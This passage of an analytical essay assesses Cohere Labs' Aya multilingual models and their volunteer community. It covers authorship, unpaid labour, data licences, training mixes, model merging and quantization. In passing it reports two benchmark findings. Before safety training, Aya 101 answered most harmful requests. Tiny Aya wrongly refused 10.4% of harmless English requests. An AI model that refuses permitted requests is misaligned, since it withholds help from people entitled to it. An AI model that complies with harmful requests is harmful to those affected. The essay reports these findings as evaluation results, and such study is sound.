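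This supports the claim that the field needs people with local knowledge, but it doesn't show that the field needs Cohere's community. *INCLUDE-2.0* lists no author with a Cohere affiliation. The project found contributors through Masakhane, a grassroots network for African language technology, and SomosNLP, a similar one for Spanish. The paper also thanks the contributors to the first version for laying the foundations. Other people carried on a project that the lab had helped to start, which is how open science is supposed to work.

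### From volunteer to researcher

The lab's community continued after Aya. Cohere Labs' *Open Science Community* page invites engineers, linguists and "lifelong learners" from more than 100 countries. Members run reading groups and talks, and in Expedition Aya they form teams that complete a small research project within weeks. A free summer school in 2025 drew over 2,000 registrations, and more than 1,300 people attended live sessions. Ahmad Anis, who helped organise the school, gives this account in Cohere Labs' *From Showing Up to Leading*. Anis had joined the community about three years earlier, expecting to lose interest in a few days, but went on to co-lead the Asian group and publish a workshop paper as first author.

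Jebish Purbey's path is closer to what Hooker had in mind at the launch. According to Cohere Labs, Purbey joined from Nepal, where there were few chances to do machine learning research, and began by working on INCLUDE and Kaleidoscope. Ram Kadiyala had led a team in Expedition Aya that studied how to detect AI-generated text in many languages. The two founded a research group, which had three papers accepted at AACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference for the Asia-Pacific region. They have since brought others into its leadership. As a co-founder, Purbey now helps choose the group's research questions.

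The lab picked these stories because they ended well. Neither includes the number of people who joined at the same time and later left, and a community of thousands would produce a few success stories even if it did nothing for most of its members. It is also impossible to tell from a single career what would have happened otherwise, since someone who founds a research group with a stranger on the internet might have found another way into research. Judging the programme would require following everyone who joined in a given year and comparing them with similar people who didn't.

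Author lists are a partial substitute, because the lab doesn't choose which ones to publish. The Aya dataset paper has 33 authors, about 1% of the registered users. Fourteen of them, including the first author, Shivalika Singh, gave the community as their affiliation. The last four places, which in this field usually go to senior researchers, went to lab staff. Authorship was broader on INCLUDE, which named 46 data contributors as authors, including Purbey. Five of those 46 were among the first ten authors listed on Kaleidoscope five months later, so some people did move from collecting data towards leading the work. But the numbers are small, and one of the five had already co-authored the Aya paper, with a university affiliation.

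Some participants later joined Cohere itself. Singh was listed under Cohere Labs by 2025. Irem Ergun, whom Cohere profiled in December 2026, also started as a community participant and now works on reinforcement learning at the company. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open-model projects, including Aya and Masakhane, and found that recruitment and career development were among the motives for such work. A job at Cohere is a good outcome for a volunteer, but it does less to spread AI research across more institutions.

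Cohere Labs' rules let volunteers propose research, but staff decide whether to approve it. Project leads are asked to define their own research scope, which the research team must approve, and the operations team checks that they have led something before. Leads of other programmes choose topics and speakers, and commit to at least three months. These conditions are normal for an organisation that lends its name and resources.

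Volunteers have even less say over the models. Linåker and colleagues found that outsiders contribute much more easily to data and evaluation than to training, which takes scarce expertise and computing power. Most of the work between a model's initial training and its release stays inside the organisation. Aya is a partial exception, because its volunteers wrote data for that stage. Collaboration went further in the BigScience Workshop, where more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries helped develop the language model BLOOM and trained it on a French public supercomputer.

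### Unpaid work

Aya's volunteers did work that Cohere, which sells multilingual models, would otherwise have had to pay for. In return they got certificates, clothing and acknowledgement, and a few became authors. Critics can fairly call this free labour, especially when the volunteers live in poor countries and the company is based in a rich one.

Singh and colleagues reply that contributors acted out of "community, identity, and social justice", and their examples are persuasive. Some volunteers contributed with their grandparents, and the Malagasy ambassador planned to use the data for voice apps for people who can't read. The lab also gave the dataset away, so Cohere's competitors can use it on the same terms. Yet people can be glad to volunteer and still deserve payment. Cohere also gains recruits and a reputation for openness, which its competitors don't get from the project.

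Contributors to *INCLUDE-2.0* could choose between money and co-authorship. The base rate was $0.50 to $0.70 per question, plus small bonuses. At those rates, Aya's 204,114 pairs would have cost between $100,000 and $145,000. Writing a thoughtful answer takes longer than copying an exam question, so a fair price might be several times higher, but a company of Cohere's size could probably still afford it.

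A lab that can't deliver a T-shirt to Yemen might also struggle to send money there, and paying per item could encourage people to rush. But paying contributors would not necessarily have reduced the number of languages covered. Romanou and colleagues offered pay or authorship and gathered questions in 32 African languages, including Jju and Tangale, which few technology companies support. They don't report how many people took the money, but their project still weakens the argument that only unpaid volunteers can reach neglected languages. Letting contributors choose between pay and authorship also seems fairer than Aya's arrangement.

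### Who controls the data

In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), the linguist Steven Bird raises an objection that payment would not settle. He writes that after generations of exploitation, Indigenous people often react badly to the idea that their languages are "data ready for the taking". Technologists who treat Indigenous knowledge as a commodity risk pushing aside the people with authority over it. Some critics reject even the term "low-resource" as Eurocentric, according to *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024).

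Aya's organisers share some of this unease. In their paper, they reject the comparison of data to oil and say that data stays connected to the people who produce it. But they released the dataset under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use it for any purpose, including profit, and nobody can recall the dataset once others have copied it. A volunteer can agree to those terms for her own sentences, but it is less clear that she can agree on behalf of a community whose songs or customs she describes.

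Other groups have written licences to keep some control over their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, requires outsiders to get permission before they use its language data. The Nwulite Obodo licence, drafted by African legal scholars, gives users in developing countries easier terms and lets communities ask for something in return from users elsewhere. Such conditions make data harder to use, including for the students and small charities that open data is meant to help. Requiring permission also depends on someone having the authority to grant it, which a Māori organisation plausibly has for its own archive but no one has on behalf of the tens of millions of people who use Telugu.

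Most of Aya's 65 languages are more like Telugu than like a small Indigenous language, so the objection matters less for them than for what the lab might do next. In *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024), Bird argues that only about 500 of the world's 7,000 languages are institutional and that the rest are mainly oral. Speakers of these oral languages deal with outsiders in a more widely used "contact language", and he thinks speech recognition and machine translation should target the contact languages instead. If he is right, adding more languages to Aya would be the wrong goal, and an Indigenous community might gain more from a system that handles its members' accents in English or Indonesian.

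### Licences on the models

Local businesses face the opposite problem, because some of the models are not open enough for them. The Aya datasets, evaluation suite and platform code are under Apache 2.0. Aya 101, the first model, has the same licence and was built on an openly licensed Google model. Aya 23 and Aya Expanse, released later in 2024, have a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. The lab based them on Cohere's Command models, and the company presumably did not want to give its product away.

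A startup in Lagos may therefore sell a service that it trained on the volunteers' data, but it needs Cohere's agreement to sell one that runs on Aya Expanse. Cohere itself may sell services built on either. The restriction is awkward for a lab that wants more people to adapt AI, since a translation service or a farming helpline often needs to charge someone to survive. Madeline Smith of Cohere says the company releases models openly so that "researchers can study, adapt, evaluate, and build on them". This is accurate for researchers, but it doesn't cover businesses that want to sell what they build.

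The lab can answer that a non-commercial model is more useful than a closed one, and that Aya Expanse might not exist without Command. The restriction also matters less to businesses than it did in 2024, because they now have alternatives. Alibaba's Qwen 3 is available in a similar size under the Apache 2.0 license, and it scored 58.6% on the *INCLUDE-2.0* questions in their original languages, against 48.0% for the larger Aya Expanse.

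## Experiments on multilingual and efficient models

The lab's fourth claim is that cheaper models let more people use AI and adapt it. Judging this claim requires knowing what a model loses when developers shrink it, and whether speakers of low-resource languages lose the most. Much of the evidence comes from the Aya models, whose training experiments also give some idea of how much the volunteers' writing improved them.

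### The low-resource double bind

Hooker worked on this problem before the lab existed. In *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) compared the amount of data available in 22 languages with the price of mobile data in the country where each has the most speakers. Languages with little data tended to be spoken in countries where a gigabyte of mobile data costs a larger share of monthly income. Until then, researchers had mostly tested model compression on languages with plenty of data.

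Three researchers trained small models with 60 million parameters each to translate English into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and, for comparison, German. The training text came from Jehovah's Witnesses' magazines, the largest source that covered all four languages. The researchers then compressed the models by pruning, which removes the parameters closest to zero.

The models kept at least 95% of their score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, after pruning removed 50% to 80% of their parameters. Scores fell sharply when 90% or more were removed, especially on less common sentences. Yet people who rated 500 pairs of translations had no clear preference between the full models and those pruned by 90%.

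When the researchers used only 200,000 sentence pairs per language, the models pruned by 90% even did better than the full ones on text unlike the magazines, such as software documentation. The full models had probably memorised oddities of their training text. On the least typical German training sentences, the full model scored 62 and the pruned one 25, but on new sentences of that kind the scores were 22.4 and 23.1. The advantage disappeared when the German model had all 1.9 million of its sentence pairs.

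This is encouraging for languages with little text. But each of these models handled one task in one language pair, while a multilingual chatbot has to fit dozens of languages and a lot of knowledge into the same parameters, so it may have fewer to spare.

### Many languages or better service

Training a model on one language can improve its performance in another, as Spanish text helps with Galician. But languages also compete for a limited number of parameters, so quality in each tends to fall as developers add more languages. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Developers can respond with a bigger model, better data or fewer languages.

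Aya 101 relied mainly on better data. In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) started from mT5, an ageing Google model with 13 billion parameters, because no newer open model covered as many languages. They compared Aya 101 with mT0, which other researchers had built from mT5 for 46 languages. mT0 averaged 72.9% on four reasoning tests, but when Üstün and colleagues extended its data to 101 languages, the average dropped to 65.8%. Aya 101 covered the same 101 languages and scored 73.9%, so most of the drop came from the data for the added languages, over half of which was from a handful of datasets, rather than from the curse of multilinguality. Aya 101 also beat BLOOMZ, which has 176 billion parameters and scored 65.5%.

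None of the four tests covers more than 15 languages, so these averages are weak evidence of performance in other languages. On a translated version of MMLU in 31 languages, Aya 101 scored 37.3% and mT0 scored 31.5%; guessing would give 25%. Professional annotators preferred Aya 101's answers about 77% of the time, both against mT0 and against the version of mT0 extended to 101 languages. But they also complained of repetition, factual errors and bad grammar, particularly in Russian and Serbian.

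Model size also affected performance. A version with 1.2 billion parameters averaged only 45.9% on the reasoning tests, and Üstün and colleagues suspected that even 13 billion was far too few for 101 languages. This was a problem for the lab, which wanted cheap models.

The lab then chose to cover fewer languages. *Multilingual Arbitrage* (2024) describes Aya 23, which supports 23 languages and builds on Cohere's stronger Command model. Its smaller version has eight billion parameters and competed with Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. Aya Expanse kept the same 23 languages, which include none from sub-Saharan Africa and only Hindi from South Asia. The new models no longer supported Malagasy, although its speakers had written thousands of examples for Aya.

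Aya Expanse scores ten points below Qwen 3 on the *INCLUDE-2.0* exams, partly because the exams cover 91 languages, most of which Aya Expanse was not designed to handle. Qwen 3 is also a newer model.

### What the volunteers' data added

The volunteers' pairs make up about 0.04% of the 513 million examples in the Aya Collection. Üstün and colleagues trained on a different mix of 203 million examples, which included 199,500 of the volunteers' pairs. They had to leave out Wolof, which the volunteers had added to the project, because mT5 had not been trained on it.

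Training used 25 million examples. The volunteers' pairs made up 10% of these, about 100 times their share before weighting, so the model was trained on each pair around 12 times. Another 70% was machine-translated, and almost a third of that was translated from answers Command had written in English. The remaining 20% came mostly from templates, which turn existing datasets into requests and answers.

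The researchers compared this mix, which they chose for the final model, with two others:

| Mix | Volunteers' pairs | Translated data | Templates and other datasets | Reasoning tests | Translation into English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More human data | 25% | 45% | 30% | 73.9% | 25.1 |
| More templates | 20% | 30% | 50% | 75.1% | 25.0 |
| More translated data (final) | 10% | 70% | 20% | 73.9% | 29.1 |

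The model trained on the final mix was clearly best at translating into English. GPT-4, acting as judge, also preferred its open-ended answers to those of the template-heavy model by 47% to 31%. The model trained on the mix with the most human data usually did worst, though often by very little. Üstün and colleagues blame repetition, since that model was trained on each of the volunteers' pairs more than 30 times and may have started to memorise them.

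The mixes differ in several ways at once, so this result doesn't show that translated text is better than human writing. The template-heavy mix, which did best on reasoning, used twice as much volunteer data as the final mix. A fair test would train one model on human examples and another on the same number of translated examples in the same languages.

In another experiment, the researchers added the sources one at a time. Adding templates and removing bad examples produced most of the gain in reasoning, and adding translated data produced most of the gain in translation. The researchers added the volunteers' pairs last, and these still improved open-ended answers, so they probably contained something that the millions of other examples lacked. The 0.04% figure excludes the templates that Aya's contributors also wrote in their own languages.

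The results suggest that volunteers were most useful for quality and local content, while machines produced most of the data. This fits the lab's claim that speakers have knowledge the field lacks.

### Teaching Aya 101 to refuse

Without safety training, Aya 101 gave harmful answers to about 90% of harmful requests in English, Arabic and Hindi. Üstün and colleagues reduced this with a method called safety context distillation:

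1. They took 1,360 harmful requests per language, translating them where necessary, and put an instruction to refuse such requests in front of each.
2. An early version of Aya responded, mostly with refusals.
3. They removed the instruction and trained the model on the bare requests and the refusals, which made up 3% of the training mix.

The resulting model behaves as if the instruction were still there. Human judges found 4% to 11% of its answers to new requests harmful. The researchers describe this as a reduction of 78% to 89%, which seems too low, because a fall from 89% to 11% is already a reduction of about 88%.

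The method also worked in languages with less data. Harmful answers in Scottish Gaelic fell from 71% to about 10%, according to GPT-4's grading. This is better than the result of Shen, Tan and colleagues, who found that safety examples did little for low-resource languages, though the models and tests were different. The method lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks by 0.2 to 3.2 points. The researchers did not test it against expert jailbreaks.

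Before the training, GPT-4 had judged fewer answers harmful in Zulu (65%) than in English. The researchers attribute this to the model's poor Zulu, which often kept it from giving usable instructions. If they are right, improving a model's command of a language can make it more dangerous in that language, so developers should repeat safety tests after each such improvement.

### Tiny Aya

Tiny Aya returned to broad coverage with about a quarter of Aya 101's parameters. Cohere's *Tiny Aya*, the company's page for developers, counts 70 supported languages but names only 67, of which 31 are European and ten African. Wolof and Malagasy are both on the list. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, describe the training in roughly these steps:

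1. They built a tokenizer that balances languages by family and script as well as by amount of text. It needs fewer tokens than its rivals for scripts such as Khmer, Telugu and Gujarati. Its large vocabulary takes up about 15% of the model's parameters.
2. They trained a base model on six trillion tokens, using 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
3. They machine-translated examples for instruction tuning and had larger models rewrite some of them to sound more natural or to include local references. For some requests, three larger models each wrote an answer, and Cohere's Command A combined the best parts.
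4. They trained one version on all regions and three on particular groups of languages.
5. They merged each regional version with the global one.

Merging combines two models by averaging their parameters:

merged parameter = (1 − a) × global parameter + a × regional parameter

If a parameter is 0.2 in the global model and 0.6 in the regional one, averaging them with a set to 0.5 gives 0.4. Averaging can work because both models started from the same base, so parameters in the same position still have similar functions. Salamanca and colleagues also tried two more complex averaging methods, and for each region they kept whichever method performed best without making the model less safe.

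They merged the models because regional training had made them less safe and worse at following instructions. Merging reversed much of this damage without further training. On a scale of 0 to 100, the regional models also score higher than the global one when translating from English, by 5.5 points for South Asian languages and 1.7 for African ones. But the two versions for other regions do much worse in African languages, so a user has to choose the right one.

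The low cost of the regional training supports the claim about adaptation. Training took 16 H100 chips less than a day, or at most 384 chip-hours. At an illustrative rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that comes to at most about $1,150, which many university groups could afford. They would still depend on a base model that few of them could afford to train, and this recipe also needs much larger models to generate the training examples.

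#### Results against its rivals

Salamanca and colleagues compared the global version of Tiny Aya with other small open models, including Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, which both have about four billion parameters. Qwen 3.5 came out a few weeks after Tiny Aya.

| Test | Tiny Aya | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended answers, 66 languages | 86.9 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Translation from English, 66 languages | 43.5 | 38.9 | 36.1 |
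| School mathematics, 35 languages | 52.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| School mathematics, African languages only | 39.2 | 17.6 | 20.9 |
| Local exams (INCLUDE), 44 languages | 45.1 | 48.9 | 56.9 |

Tiny Aya writes and translates better on average but does worse on tests of knowledge. Its scores for open-ended answers vary much less between languages, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points compared with 24.9 for Gemma 3. The result for mathematics in African languages is probably the most persuasive, because native speakers checked the translated questions and the margin is large.

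The first row deserves more caution because the researchers translated the test questions with the same systems that had translated the training data, which may favour Tiny Aya, and another language model graded the answers. In the safety tests, Tiny Aya gave safe answers 91.1% of the time across ten languages, against 88.7% for Gemma 3, but the judge was Command A, which had also helped write the training answers. In English, Tiny Aya also wrongly refused harmless requests more often, at 10.4% against 3.6%.

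Tiny Aya performs less well on questions about local culture. In a test of social norms in 75 countries, it beat Gemma 3 in only 39, even though the researchers counted whichever version of Tiny Aya did best in each country. On everyday facts, the models answered better in English than in local languages, and the gap was widest in Africa and South Asia.

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) later found less balance, reporting that Tiny Aya strongly favours the languages with the most resources and underperforms on those with low or middling resources. The test includes languages such as Abkhaz and Apurinã, which aren't on Tiny Aya's list of supported languages. The model's performance may therefore be balanced mainly across the languages on that list, which includes no Indigenous language of the Americas.

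The community had a smaller part in this model than in the first Aya. All the listed authors worked at Cohere or its lab. They thank 47 people, including Ahmad Anis, for checking lists of common words in their languages, which helped to filter the training text. This work was useful, but it gave speakers much less influence than writing examples did for the first Aya.

### Running a model on a phone

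The memory needed to store a model's parameters, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. Aya 101 has 13 billion parameters, so at 16 bits each it needs 26 GB, which is more than phones and most laptops have. Tiny Aya has 3.35 billion parameters, so at 4 bits each it needs about 1.7 GB, or about a fifteenth as much.

In practice, the version that Salamanca and colleagues recommend takes 2.14 GB, because its format stores some values with more than four bits. It produces 32 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro and about ten on an iPhone 13, so a 100-token answer takes roughly three seconds on the newer phone and ten on the older one, which also takes longer to start answering. Without quantization, the model ran out of memory even on the newer phone.

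These speeds make offline use realistic, but the only phones in the test were iPhones. Many people in low-income countries have cheaper phones with less memory, and the results don't show how well Tiny Aya would run on those.

Quantization also loses information, since it rounds a model's parameters and four bits can represent only 16 values. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) tested compressed versions of four models, with 8 to 103 billion parameters, in up to 23 languages. Performance fell more in some languages than in others, although compression occasionally improved results.

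One possible cause is the text that guides the compression. A common method, k-quantization, uses a sample document to find the most important parameters and stores those with more bits. If the sample is in English, the method might sacrifice parameters that matter for other languages. But *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports no disproportionate loss in other languages.

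Salamanca and colleagues nevertheless found that Tiny Aya generally lost more quality in languages with less text on the web, though the losses levelled off among the languages with the least. Both findings could be right. The choice of sample may do little harm, while any compression may do more harm to languages the model has learned less well.

Quantization lowered the average score on open-ended answers by only 1.4 points, leaving Tiny Aya at about 85.5, still ahead of uncompressed Gemma 3. Efficient models can therefore still help, though quantization weakens the claim that they help everyone equally. Someone without a reliable connection is better off with a slightly worse model that runs on a phone than with a better model that can't.

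### Evidence of use

Gülen (2026) reported in *Cohere launches Tiny Aya multilingual AI models for 70+ languages* that Cohere launched Tiny Aya at the India AI Summit. It is much harder to establish whether people in the Global South now rely on the model than whether it runs. Download counts don't show whether people rely on it, because automated systems may download the same model many times, and a single copy can serve thousands of people or nobody.

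Developers have adapted the model for several purposes. *tr hi s2st v0.1* turns it into a speech translator between Turkish and Hindi, and was built using chips from a Google research programme. Michael Chang, a member of the lab's community, leads an effort to make the model understand images, which Chang's *Tiny Aya Vision* describes as still in progress. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), a study of reasoning in different languages, used the base model after extending the amount of text it can handle from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The lab has also released its own reasoning versions. One of them learned from reasoning written in English for questions in 44 other languages, according to Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker*.

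All of these are research projects or model releases. No documented case has been found of a school, clinic, farming service or similar organisation in the Global South using an Aya model with a known number of users. The Malagasy ambassador's voice apps for people who can't read would be such a case, but the published account describes only a plan. Being on WhatsApp made Aya easier to reach, but that doesn't show how much people used it. Some organisations may be using the models without publicising it, particularly since offline use leaves no public record. For now, there is stronger evidence that cheaper models let more people adapt AI than that many more people use it as a result.
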